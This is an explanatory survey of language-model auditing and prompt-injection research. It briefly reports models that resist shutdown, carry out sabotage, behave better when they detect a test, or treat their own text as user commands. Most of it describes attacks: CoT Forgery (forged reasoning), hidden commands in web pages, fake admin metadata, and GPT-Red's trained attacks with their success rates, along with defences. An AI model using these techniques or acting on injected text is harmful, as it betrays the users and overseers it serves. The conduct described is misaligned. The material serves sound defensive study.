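A second Anthropic tool, Bloom, starts from a behaviour that the tester has chosen. It generates many scenarios in which the behaviour might occur and measures how often it occurs and how serious it is. The first results covered four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction over a long task, resisting shutdown or replacement (self-preservation), and favouring itself when making a judgement. Searching for new behaviours, as the first tool does, is a poor way to measure frequency because the search can pursue whatever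 looks odd. A fixed set of scenarios can give a rate, but only for behaviours that someone thought to include.

An audit of an agent also has to establish why the model acted as it did. When a model acts against the people it works for, Anthropic tries to determine whether it failed to see the harm by mistake or saw it and decided to go ahead, because the two cases need different safeguards. The evidence includes what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and whether small changes to the situation changed its behaviour.

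The most serious objection to these audits is that the target may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, so it looks safer than it is. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of some kind, but detects 80% of the simulated ones and behaves perfectly in those. The audit will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If a newer model would misbehave just as often in real use but detects 95% of the simulations, its measured rate will be 0.5% and it will appear four times as safe.

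A test can also overstate a model's bad behavior if the model treats an obviously invented situation as a story and plays the villain. An alarming transcript from an implausible scenario is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

Both errors are more likely in tests of agents than in single questions. A question about grout looks much the same whether a person or a program wrote it, but a simulated company needs staff, emails, files and software replies, and one inconsistency among them may reveal the test. Reading the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested would catch some cases, but it can't rule the problem out. Anthropic itself treats these transcripts with caution because they may not faithfully show why a model acted. Another check is to make the scenario more realistic. If the behaviour changes, the earlier rate was partly a product of the test.

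### How common is a failure that a search finds?

Searching millions of prompts and reporting the worst reply proves that the reply is possible, but not that any user will ever see it. Chowdhury and colleagues took a first step toward measuring how often such replies occur by running each prompt many times. They found the behavior in anywhere from about 1% of a prompt's replies to nearly all of them. Anthropic also opens each part of its analysis with the clearest transcript it found, then adds similar cases and estimates of frequency.

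These rates apply only to prompts that the tester has already selected. As Schwettmann says, they don't show how likely such a situation is in the real world. The number of people affected depends on both the rate and how often such prompts occur. Suppose one kind of prompt produces a dangerous reply half the time but occurs in only one of every 10 million conversations. In a billion conversations, it will produce about 50 dangerous replies. Another kind produces a dangerous reply only 1% of the time but occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, so it will produce about 1,000. A catalogue ranked by how shocking or consistent the replies are would put the first kind above the second.

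A company with access to its users' conversations can measure this directly. Outsiders usually lack that access, so Transluce is building simulated users to let them at least compare models.

Before release, even the company has no users to observe, and a small test will usually miss rare failures that will appear across billions of requests in real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

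The method estimates the probability, however small, that each test request produces the behaviour, and uses the largest of these values to forecast what would happen with far more requests. Two requests may both get safe replies every time, even though the probability of a bad one is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second. An ordinary test misses this difference. If the largest values keep rising as the test grows from 100 requests to 1,000 and then 10,000, the developer has a warning before any bad reply has occurred.

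The forecast assumes that later requests will resemble the ones in the test. That is reasonable for users who keep asking ordinary questions, but not for an attacker, who will look for requests unlike any the developer has tried.

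## Models that judge who is speaking by how the text sounds

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used an attack to study how language models represent the source of each piece of text they receive. They argue that models infer the source mainly from how the text sounds, even when a marker in the input gives the true source. They call this role confusion.

### Roles and their authority

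Role tags are the markers that separate the parts of a chat model's input. Each tag gives the source of the text that follows, and each source has a different authority. The developer's system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank tool output, such as a web page. The model should use tool output as information but never obey it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply. The reasoning has its own tag, and the reply has an "assistant" tag. The model should rely on its reasoning, because reasoning would be pointless if the model had to re-examine every conclusion afterwards.

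The application's software adds the tags. If a user types something that looks like a tag, the software normally turns it into ordinary characters, so an attacker can't forge a real tag but can still choose the wording and style of the text.

Around 2020, language models continued whatever text they received, so people typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" to get an answer instead of another question. Developers later turned these labels into tags and added new ones as they needed them, but nobody planned the tags as a security boundary.

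Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model to resist a prompt injection. Suppose a web page contains a command to upload a file of passwords. A model that perceives roles correctly ignores the command because it came from a web page, however the attacker words it. A model that has memorised known attacks refuses because its training included many similar commands. Both would do well on a test of familiar attacks, but only the model that perceives roles correctly should also resist unfamiliar ones.

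### Imitating the model's own reasoning

To tell these two explanations apart, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that should fail if the model relies on the tags. They call it CoT Forgery, after "chain of thought", another name for a model's reasoning. A second language model writes a passage that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. The attacker puts this passage in a user message or a web page, so it carries a user or tool tag. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights and makes only one attempt per request.

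They tried it on six OpenAI models with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak benchmark. The plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning raised the average success rate to about 60%. The rate was over 80% for o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. On three models from other companies, it was 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

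In another test, an agent had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. The attack counted as a success if the agent tried to upload the file, even if the upload failed. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, for which the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the rates to 56–70%.

To test whether models comply because they find the forged argument convincing, Ye and colleagues replaced the arguments with absurd ones, such as that the request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones.

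They also tried the reverse, keeping the argument and changing the style. They instructed a language model to rewrite each forged passage in more ordinary prose while preserving its content. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop for every model. The rewriting may have weakened some of the arguments, but that can hardly explain the drop, since even absurd arguments worked in the original style.

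### How the role probes work

These results show that style matters, but they don't show what happens inside the model. Ye and colleagues therefore built role probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. They made them in four steps:

1. Take 250 passages of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with chat, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. Make a copy of each passage for every role, identical except for the tags around it.
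3. Run the copies through the model and record the activity at every token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. For each layer, train a linear classifier to predict from a token's activity which tags surrounded it.

If h is the activity at a token, the classifier computes a score for each role r and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(r\mid h)=\frac{e^{\,w_r\cdot h+b_r}}{\sum_s e^{\,w_s\cdot h+b_s}}$$

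Training sets the weights w and the constants b. If the scores for five roles are 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first role's probability is about 78%. The probability of the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness". The user score ("Userness") and the others are defined the same way.

The identical passages matter because tags and style almost always go together in real conversations. Text with a user tag tends to contain questions, and text with a reasoning tag sounds like analysis. A probe trained on real conversations could learn to recognise questions and analysis without learning anything about tags. When every passage appears with every tag, neither topic nor style can help the probe tell the tags apart.

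Position could still reveal the role, because in many models the reply comes after the reasoning. To control for this, Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block before each copy in the assistant role, and matching filler at the start of the other copies.

### What the probes found

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b reasoned before each reply. With the correct tags, the average reasoning score was 85% for the reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the replies. The probes had never been trained on a conversation, so this was a good sign that they worked.

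They then removed all the tags. A probe that responds only to tags should no longer find the reasoning, but the reasoning still scored 83% on average. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as though a user had typed all of it. The reasoning still scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

The probes had learned only how tags affect the model's activity, so the style of the reasoning must affect it in a similar way. When the style and the tag disagreed, the style had a much stronger effect.

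Those three figures come from one conversation with one model. A broader test used 200 conversations and four models, with the user's messages placed inside tool tags, as in a prompt injection. If the tags determined the role, the user score should have fallen to nearly zero.

| Model | User score with user tags | User score with tool tags | Tool score with tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
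| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags do shift the scores a little, so Ye and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's representations. In the agent attacks with forged reasoning, the hidden command had an average user score of 51% and a tool score of 33%.

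A linear probe also can't show that tags and style activate the same feature. A measurement along one direction picks up every feature whose direction overlaps with it (see the discussion of superposition), so "has a reasoning tag" and "sounds like reasoning" could be separate features that both raise the score. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying the two are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections".

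Position seems to mark text as system text, much as style marks text as belonging to the other roles. In gpt-oss-20b, the first tokens of a conversation had system scores near 100% even without tags, and later tokens scored steadily lower. When Ye and colleagues moved a correctly tagged system prompt to token 100, its system score was only about 5%. This may explain why long system prompts lose priority to the user's instructions.

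### Confusion and attack success

If role confusion makes attacks work, the probe scores should predict which attacks succeed before the model writes anything. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Rewriting the forged reasoning in ordinary prose reduced its score to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attacks' success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

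Half of these attempts used the rewritten passages, however, which both score low and usually fail. That difference alone could produce much of the rise. A further test on gpt-oss-20b is more informative because it changed one aspect of the style at a time:

| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One typical phrase | 65% | 42% |
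| Five typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

Attack success falls with the score, even for small changes. The starting rate of 61% matches the average for all six models, but the rate reported for gpt-oss-20b alone is over 80%, so the differences between the rows are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Users don't share a single style, so Ye and colleagues needed another way to vary the score for ordinary prompt injections. They kept the command the same and surrounded it with 212 different frames. Some stated that the command came from the user or a tool, others copied the chat format of a different model, and 30 gave no information about the source. The researchers hid the framed commands in Wikipedia pages, ran 1,000 trials with an agent based on gpt-oss-20b, and measured the user score of the command alone.

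The agent tried to upload the secret file in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. About a quarter of the frames (24%) claimed that the command came from the user, but every frame in the top 5% by user score did. Simply stating in the web page that the command came from the user was therefore enough to shift how the model represented it.

Even in a statistical model that accounted for the role claimed in the frame, a user score ten percentage points higher was associated with about 80% higher odds of success.

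Similar confusion can happen without an attacker. In an extended write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues mention that Claude models sometimes write something that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real one. An agent that does this could approve its own actions.

### Cause and correlation

Ye and colleagues changed only the text, and their experiments show that wording affects both attack success and the probe scores. The experiments don't show that the change in role makes the attack succeed. A certain style might weaken a model's refusal directly and raise the reasoning score only as a side effect. To rule this out, researchers need to keep the text the same and change the model's internal activity, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

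*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reports a test of this kind on two models. On gpt-oss-20b, successful injections had higher user scores than failed ones in all 12 layers examined, and pushing the model's activity along the role direction changed the success rate. On Qwen3-30B, the user score did not predict success, and pushing along the role direction had no effect. Pushing along a different direction, which Russinovich found by comparing injections the model followed with ones it resisted, did change the success rate.

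This limits how far the agent result applies. Ye and colleagues tested the attack on nine models and the probes on four, but linked probe scores to attack success only on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-30B, the probe also gave user-style text inside tool tags a high user score, but that score apparently has little to do with whether the model follows an injection.

Even on gpt-oss-20b, the injected text looked more like tool output than the legitimate text beside it did in 96% of Russinovich's samples. To succeed, an injection may only have to resemble a user's message more than a failed injection does, even if it wouldn't pass for one.

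If pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction doesn't change its behaviour, that doesn't refute role confusion either. The probe may measure a consequence of the role the model has assigned, and changing that consequence wouldn't necessarily change the role or the behaviour that follows from it.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a gap of this kind in Qwen-2.5-7B. They studied a slightly different distinction, whether a command is an instruction to carry out or part of a text to process. A probe could read this distinction from the model's activity even when quotation marks and other formatting were misleading. To test whether the distinction affected behaviour, they took pairs of requests that needed different tools and copied the activity along the direction that encoded it from one request into the other. This never changed the model's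 choice of tool in layers 8 to 16, but it did so 82% to 98% of the time in layers 18 to 22.

A probe can therefore find information in a layer where changing that information has little effect. But both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the swap did not change a command's authority. The late layers may use the same direction to choose a tool.

Some failures also seem to happen after the model has represented the situation correctly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines conflicts between system and user instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. The model usually followed the user, but its internal activity predicted which instruction it would follow. Shifting that activity towards the system instruction raised compliance with it from 13% to 53%, though the test covered only four kinds of conflict.

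Russinovich saw something similar with AGRI, a defence proposed in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). AGRI uses a probe to detect that the model has read an injection, and inserts protective text at the start of the model's reasoning. When an attacker adapted to the defence, the probe often detected the injection but the model followed it anyway. Better role perception would not necessarily help in such cases, because the model already had the information and did not act on it.

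### Defences

Developers can train a model on each new attack. In their write-up, updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, rather than to perceive roles correctly. A model that can't tell where reasoning came from would then have to distrust its genuine reasoning too. Similarly, a model that treats every upload request as a possible attack will refuse some genuine ones. The next section discusses a forged-reasoning attack on a later model, GPT-5.6.

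A more lasting solution would make the model represent the text's true role more strongly. A tag marks only the start and end of a passage, which may be thousands of tokens long. ASIDE, one of the methods Russinovich describes, instead rotates the embedding of every data token, so each one carries a marker of its source. Role probes could test whether such a method works. If it does, a user-style command in a web page should have a high tool score and a low user score, even in a style the developers had never seen. The test would be most informative on models where the score is known to affect behaviour.

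Ye and colleagues also propose looking for text whose measured role doesn't match its tag, which might reveal an injection before the model responds. The results on Qwen3-30B suggest that such a detector would work better on some models than on others.

CounterSteer, Russinovich's own defence, changes the model's activity directly. For each model, it finds a direction in that activity that separates followed injections from resisted ones, then subtracts a fixed amount along that direction at every token of tool output, so it doesn't have to detect the injection first. On five open models, it reduced attack success rates from between 21% and 100% to at most 17%. An automated attacker that adapted to the defence still succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, down from 67%, and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, down from 73%. In ordinary use, the five models kept 93% to 100% of their performance on agent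 tasks, but gpt-oss-20b became noticeably worse at some tasks that required reasoning about the altered text.

The defence is much weaker when the attacker wants the agent to use the right tool with the wrong details, such as a different recipient for an email. An adaptive search broke the defence in 13 of 18 such cases. Probes could not predict from the injected text whether the model would use the attacker's value, but they could once the model was writing that value. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. The instruction was then part of the model's own reasoning, with the correct tag, so even perfect role perception might not stop the attack.

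Russinovich therefore recommends adding a check outside the model. The software that runs an agent can track which text came from the user and which came from a web page, regardless of how the text sounds. ROPE, a system of this kind, allows a value into a sensitive tool call only if it can trace the value to the user or to a source the user named. Russinovich did not test the two defences together.

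## GPT-Red: an attacker model trained alongside its targets

A developer can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. This takes a large supply of attacks, because a model trained on a small, fixed collection tends to resist those attacks but stay vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI gets these attacks from GPT-Red, a language model that it trained to attack its other models and does not release. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* how they trained it together with its targets and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

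OpenAI already had a smaller project of this kind. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in its web browser. GPT-Red's training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

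### What the attacker may change

GPT-Red can edit one tool result, or a few unprivileged files, that the target model reads while doing a task. For example, it can replace one result when the target searches the web, or alter a downloaded market report when the target is making slides. It can't edit privileged files, such as a file of a user's standing instructions for a coding agent.

The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace. It can't read the target's weights, but it can send the target a limited number of queries. Sometimes it sees everything the target did in response, often with the probability of each token, which is more than most real attackers would get.

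Each attack has a stated goal, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address, running untrusted code or deleting a directory. Programs and language models reject attacks that break the rules, for example because the text is too long or doesn't fit the format of a real tool result. Without these checks, GPT-Red could earn rewards by changing things that no real attacker controls.

Wallace and colleagues adapted most of the training tasks from ones OpenAI already used to teach its models useful work, including browsing, handling email and calendars, calling software functions and writing code. They interrupted the target during a task and let GPT-Red edit what the target read next. Any new task that OpenAI creates for ordinary training can therefore become a new setting for attacks.

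In some tasks GPT-Red has to submit an image. In one example, it made a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included a web address for stealing data. Other tasks cover jailbreaks and direct prompt injections, such as a user message that tries to get the target to reveal a secret PIN.

### How the attacker tries out drafts

GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool for testing draft attacks on the target. It writes a draft to a file and submits it to the tool, which inserts the draft at the chosen point, runs the target, and returns the result with comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, much as a human tester would.

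GPT-Red can also write programs that do the testing. In one transcript, it wrote a script that ran five versions of an attack five times each and counted the target's answers. In another, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker model with no special training succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it made each attempt independently. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

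### The training loop

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. Each round of training has seven steps:

1. Choose a task, with its conversation and files, and a target model.
2. Choose the place where the attacker may insert text, and give it a goal.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the target until it submits a final attack. Discard the test runs.
4. Check that the attack follows the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
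5. Insert the attack and let the target continue its task from that point.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and reward the target for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
7. Update the weights of both models.

The target's reward depends on the original task as well as the attack, so it can't do well just by stopping work at the first suspicious sentence.

The attacker and target train at the same time, unlike in the Go experiments, where KataGo and its attacker took turns training against a fixed opponent. The attacker's success rate rises when it finds a tactic that works and falls when the target learns to resist it. Early in training, the attacker used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later, it began to forge reasoning, the attack that Ye and colleagues discovered independently. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every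 version of the target, so the attacker had not simply forgotten its old tactics as it learned new ones.

A controlled comparison gives the best evidence that training the attacker and target together helps. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model with the draft-testing tool, and an attacker that trained alongside it. The small model's resistance to new direct prompt injections improved fastest and ended highest when it trained against the third kind.

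### Why one target was not enough

When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single target, it often settled on a narrow set of tactics, as the earlier attacker did with its questions about invisibility. Adding targets that resist different attacks makes relying on a few tactics less rewarding. Suppose one tactic works 90% of the time on one target and 10% of the time on three others. An attacker that always uses it succeeds 30% of the time on average. If each target also has its own weakness that the right tactic exploits 60% of the time, an attacker that probes the target and then chooses that tactic succeeds twice as often.

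Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to adapt its attacks to the target. They also tried training only the attacker, which became good at beating the model it trained against but did worse on other models and was more likely to repeat itself.

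### The competition used as a test

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI companies and the British and US government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

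Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a conversation. The contestant could read the conversation, knew which harmful action to cause, and controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the contestant had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

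A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios the attack also had to stay hidden, so a language model checked that the agent's final reply gave no sign of the action. This requirement is sensible because few users read an agent's full record of tool calls.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. A model's score on a difficult science test was only weakly related to how well it resisted attacks.

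Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

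Forged reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 identified tactics, at 4.3%, though most of the others were between 3% and 4%. Most of the models ran with their own reasoning turned off, so these results don't show how well the tactic works on a model that is reasoning. The rates also don't measure risk in ordinary use, because a real attacker rarely sees the conversation or knows which tools the agent has.

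### GPT-Red's results as an attacker

OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from the tool for testing drafts, not from its special training.

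The 13% may be the success rate of a typical human attack, not the share of scenarios that the contestants collectively broke. Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average success rates, and the contestants broke GPT-5.1 in well over 13% of scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues list 109 successful attacks against it and kept at most nine per scenario for each model, so contestants must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about 32%. OpenAI's copy may also have used different scenarios or settings. GPT-Red probably still did better than the contestants, but by less than "84% against 13%" suggests.

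In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. To change the price, GPT-Red used fake metadata that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. The test covered only one agent, and few outsiders would have such a good simulation to practise on, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system.

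The third test used ten data-theft scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. The target was a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each had three runs, in which they could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what they had learned from earlier ones. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

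### Training and testing GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training. It had already used attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

To test GPT-5.6 on attacks it had not seen, Wallace and colleagues separated the training and test material in three ways. First, they ran each attack several times against a target model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of the attacks and kept the more successful half for testing. Second, they held back one dataset from each area, such as web search or function calling. Third, they kept all agentic coding tasks out of this training to test whether the resistance carried over to a new kind of work.

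The table gives the main results for GPT-5.6.

| Attacks | Result |
|---|---|
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Contestants' attacks from the competition, replayed | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Held-back attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Forged reasoning in direct prompt injections | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
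| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in general | 0.05% succeeded |

The same model fails on one attack in 2,000 by one measure and on almost half by another, mainly because the researchers chose the attacks differently. The low figure is an average over everything GPT-Red tried, while the high figure comes from held-back attacks, many of which the researchers picked because they worked. Some of the remaining failures are errors in the tests, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from reaching 100%.

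The figure of under 4% can't be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1 either, because the first is an average over attempts and OpenAI describes the second as a share of scenarios. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the newer rate as about 3.8%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if the attempts were independent. A real attacker should succeed less often, because OpenAI's test left out the additional safeguards around a deployed model.

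GPT-5.6 is also more capable than GPT-5.1 and had other training besides GPT-Red's attacks, so the rise from 5.2% to 95.9% does not measure how much those attacks contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train a second GPT-5.6 without them, which would be very expensive.

### What the scores leave open

OpenAI built the attacker, trained the target, wrote most of the tests and graded the results. Of the six sets of direct prompt injections it used to compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6, only one came from outside the company. A developer that designs both the training and the tests can easily give them the same blind spots, even without cheating. Some developers commission outside tests as well. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists prompt injection tests by Gray Swan.

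Some attacks scored as successes for GPT-Red do not reveal security failures. In one example, the developer's instructions ban emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The grading program treats Chinese characters as banned symbols, so an ordinary Chinese reply counts as a failure, although most people would say the target did nothing wrong. In another, the attacker asks for JSON, a structured data format, with 50 levels of nesting, and succeeds if the target gets the number of brackets wrong. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous rules, and they made a separate test set of such attacks.

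This affects training as well as scores. A target penalised for replying in Chinese may learn to read its instructions more literally than any developer wanted. The problem should be smaller for indirect injections, where success usually means a definite harmful action such as uploading a password file.

GPT-Red also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so the low failure rates for text injections may not hold there. An attacker who can reply to the agent several times might gradually lead it towards an action it would refuse if asked outright. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. The competition can't rule this out, because it fixed the scenario, the goal and the place to put the text for both people and GPT-Red. Finding an unexpected way into a system is a large part of a human tester's work, and these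 tests did not measure it.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that its tests for false refusals suggest the model isn't just refusing more.

### Better role perception or familiar patterns

Ye and colleagues distinguished between perceiving roles correctly and memorising known attacks. Either could explain GPT-5.6's resistance.

The rise to 95.9% on forged reasoning can't settle this, because a model that had only learned to recognise the style of these attacks would also score well. The test attacks came from an attacker that specialised in forged reasoning. GPT-Red uses the same tactic, so GPT-5.6 had probably been trained on many examples of it.

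The results on coding tasks are better evidence of a general improvement, because GPT-5.6 had not trained against attacks in that area. But GPT-Red still generated those attacks, so they may follow the same patterns as the ones used in training. GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the contestants' attacks, which did not come from GPT-Red. However, the contestants wrote them for models from 2025, and many of the tactics were well known by the time OpenAI trained GPT-5.6.

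Wallace and colleagues also publish eight randomly chosen examples of attacks on GPT-5.6 and an older model. In one, GPT-5.6's reasoning dismisses the injected text because it is untrusted tool output, as one would expect from a model that perceives roles correctly. In others, the reasoning describes the text as malicious or weird, which fits a model that recognises suspicious wording. Eight examples are very few, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its behaviour.

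OpenAI could investigate this with role probes, since it has the weights. Outsiders could try a simpler test by giving the model the same ordinary, polite instruction in a tool result and, separately, as a user's message. A model that perceives roles should act only on the user's message, while one that relies on suspicious wording to spot attacks should act on both, because neither looks like an attack.

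### Tests by outsiders and later models

*Climbing the Hill*, a September 2026 study, trained its own attacker by reinforcement learning, with GPT-5.6 Terra as one of the targets. Terra is cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the family. The attacker at first broke 6.1% of Terra's test cases within ten attempts, and 45.0% after more training against Terra.

The researchers couldn't afford to train against Sol, so they tried the same attacker on it without further training. It succeeded in 2.9% of cases on the first attempt and 7.3% within ten. The ten-attempt rate was 16.7% for GitHub tasks but only 2.5% for everyday tasks. They call this a weak attack, but point out that the attacker's results on Terra were about as weak before the additional training.

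GPT-Red could test drafts of its attacks on GPT-5.6, but it had been trained only on models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, KataGo's defences repeatedly failed against attackers retrained on the new version. OpenAI's main result, the figure of under 4%, is therefore a good estimate of how GPT-5.6 holds up against the existing GPT-Red, but it may be far too low for an attacker trained on GPT-5.6. OpenAI is well placed to test this.

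Results from other benchmarks are mixed. On the benchmark that Schneier quoted, Sol failed ten times as often as Claude Opus 5. *INFUSE* (2026) found that injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against GPT-5.4, but it did not report a result for GPT-5.6. The drop fits OpenAI's account, since GPT-5.4 had trained on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red. But the rate for GPT-5 Nano, a small model from before that training, was only 8.4%, possibly because a weak agent often fails at the attacker's task too.

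The only figures so far for the next generation, GPT-6 Sol, are OpenAI's own. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the company reported in October 2026 that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. These figures can't show whether GPT-6 Sol is more robust than GPT-5.6 unless both models were given the same tests.

Gray Swan began a larger competition on indirect prompt injection the same month. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The models on the public platform have their safeguards switched on, whereas in 2025 the organisers asked for filters to be turned off. The new success rates will therefore better reflect what an attacker would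 face in practice, but they won't be directly comparable with the old ones.

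## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

A defence can get a perfect score only because the attacks in the test are out of date. AgentDojo, a common prompt-injection benchmark, includes a ready-made attack that testers insert into the emails, messages and files an agent reads during office tasks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran this attack on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defence, and it never succeeded. A search that adjusted its attacks to the model's responses succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A useless defence added to this model would therefore have seemed to work perfectly against the ready-made attack.

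Many developers also design a defence against known attacks and then test it on similar ones. A good result shows only that the defence works against attacks like those it was designed for.

### Image defences that hid their gradients

The same thing had already happened in research on image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed robustness against attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

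A gradient attack needs a nonzero gradient to follow. If a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search gets stuck. Images that fool the network still exist, but the attacker needs a better way to find them. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get the network's answer, but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of the rounding step. When a defence altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

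One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones and four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack, with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had lowered accuracy under attack.

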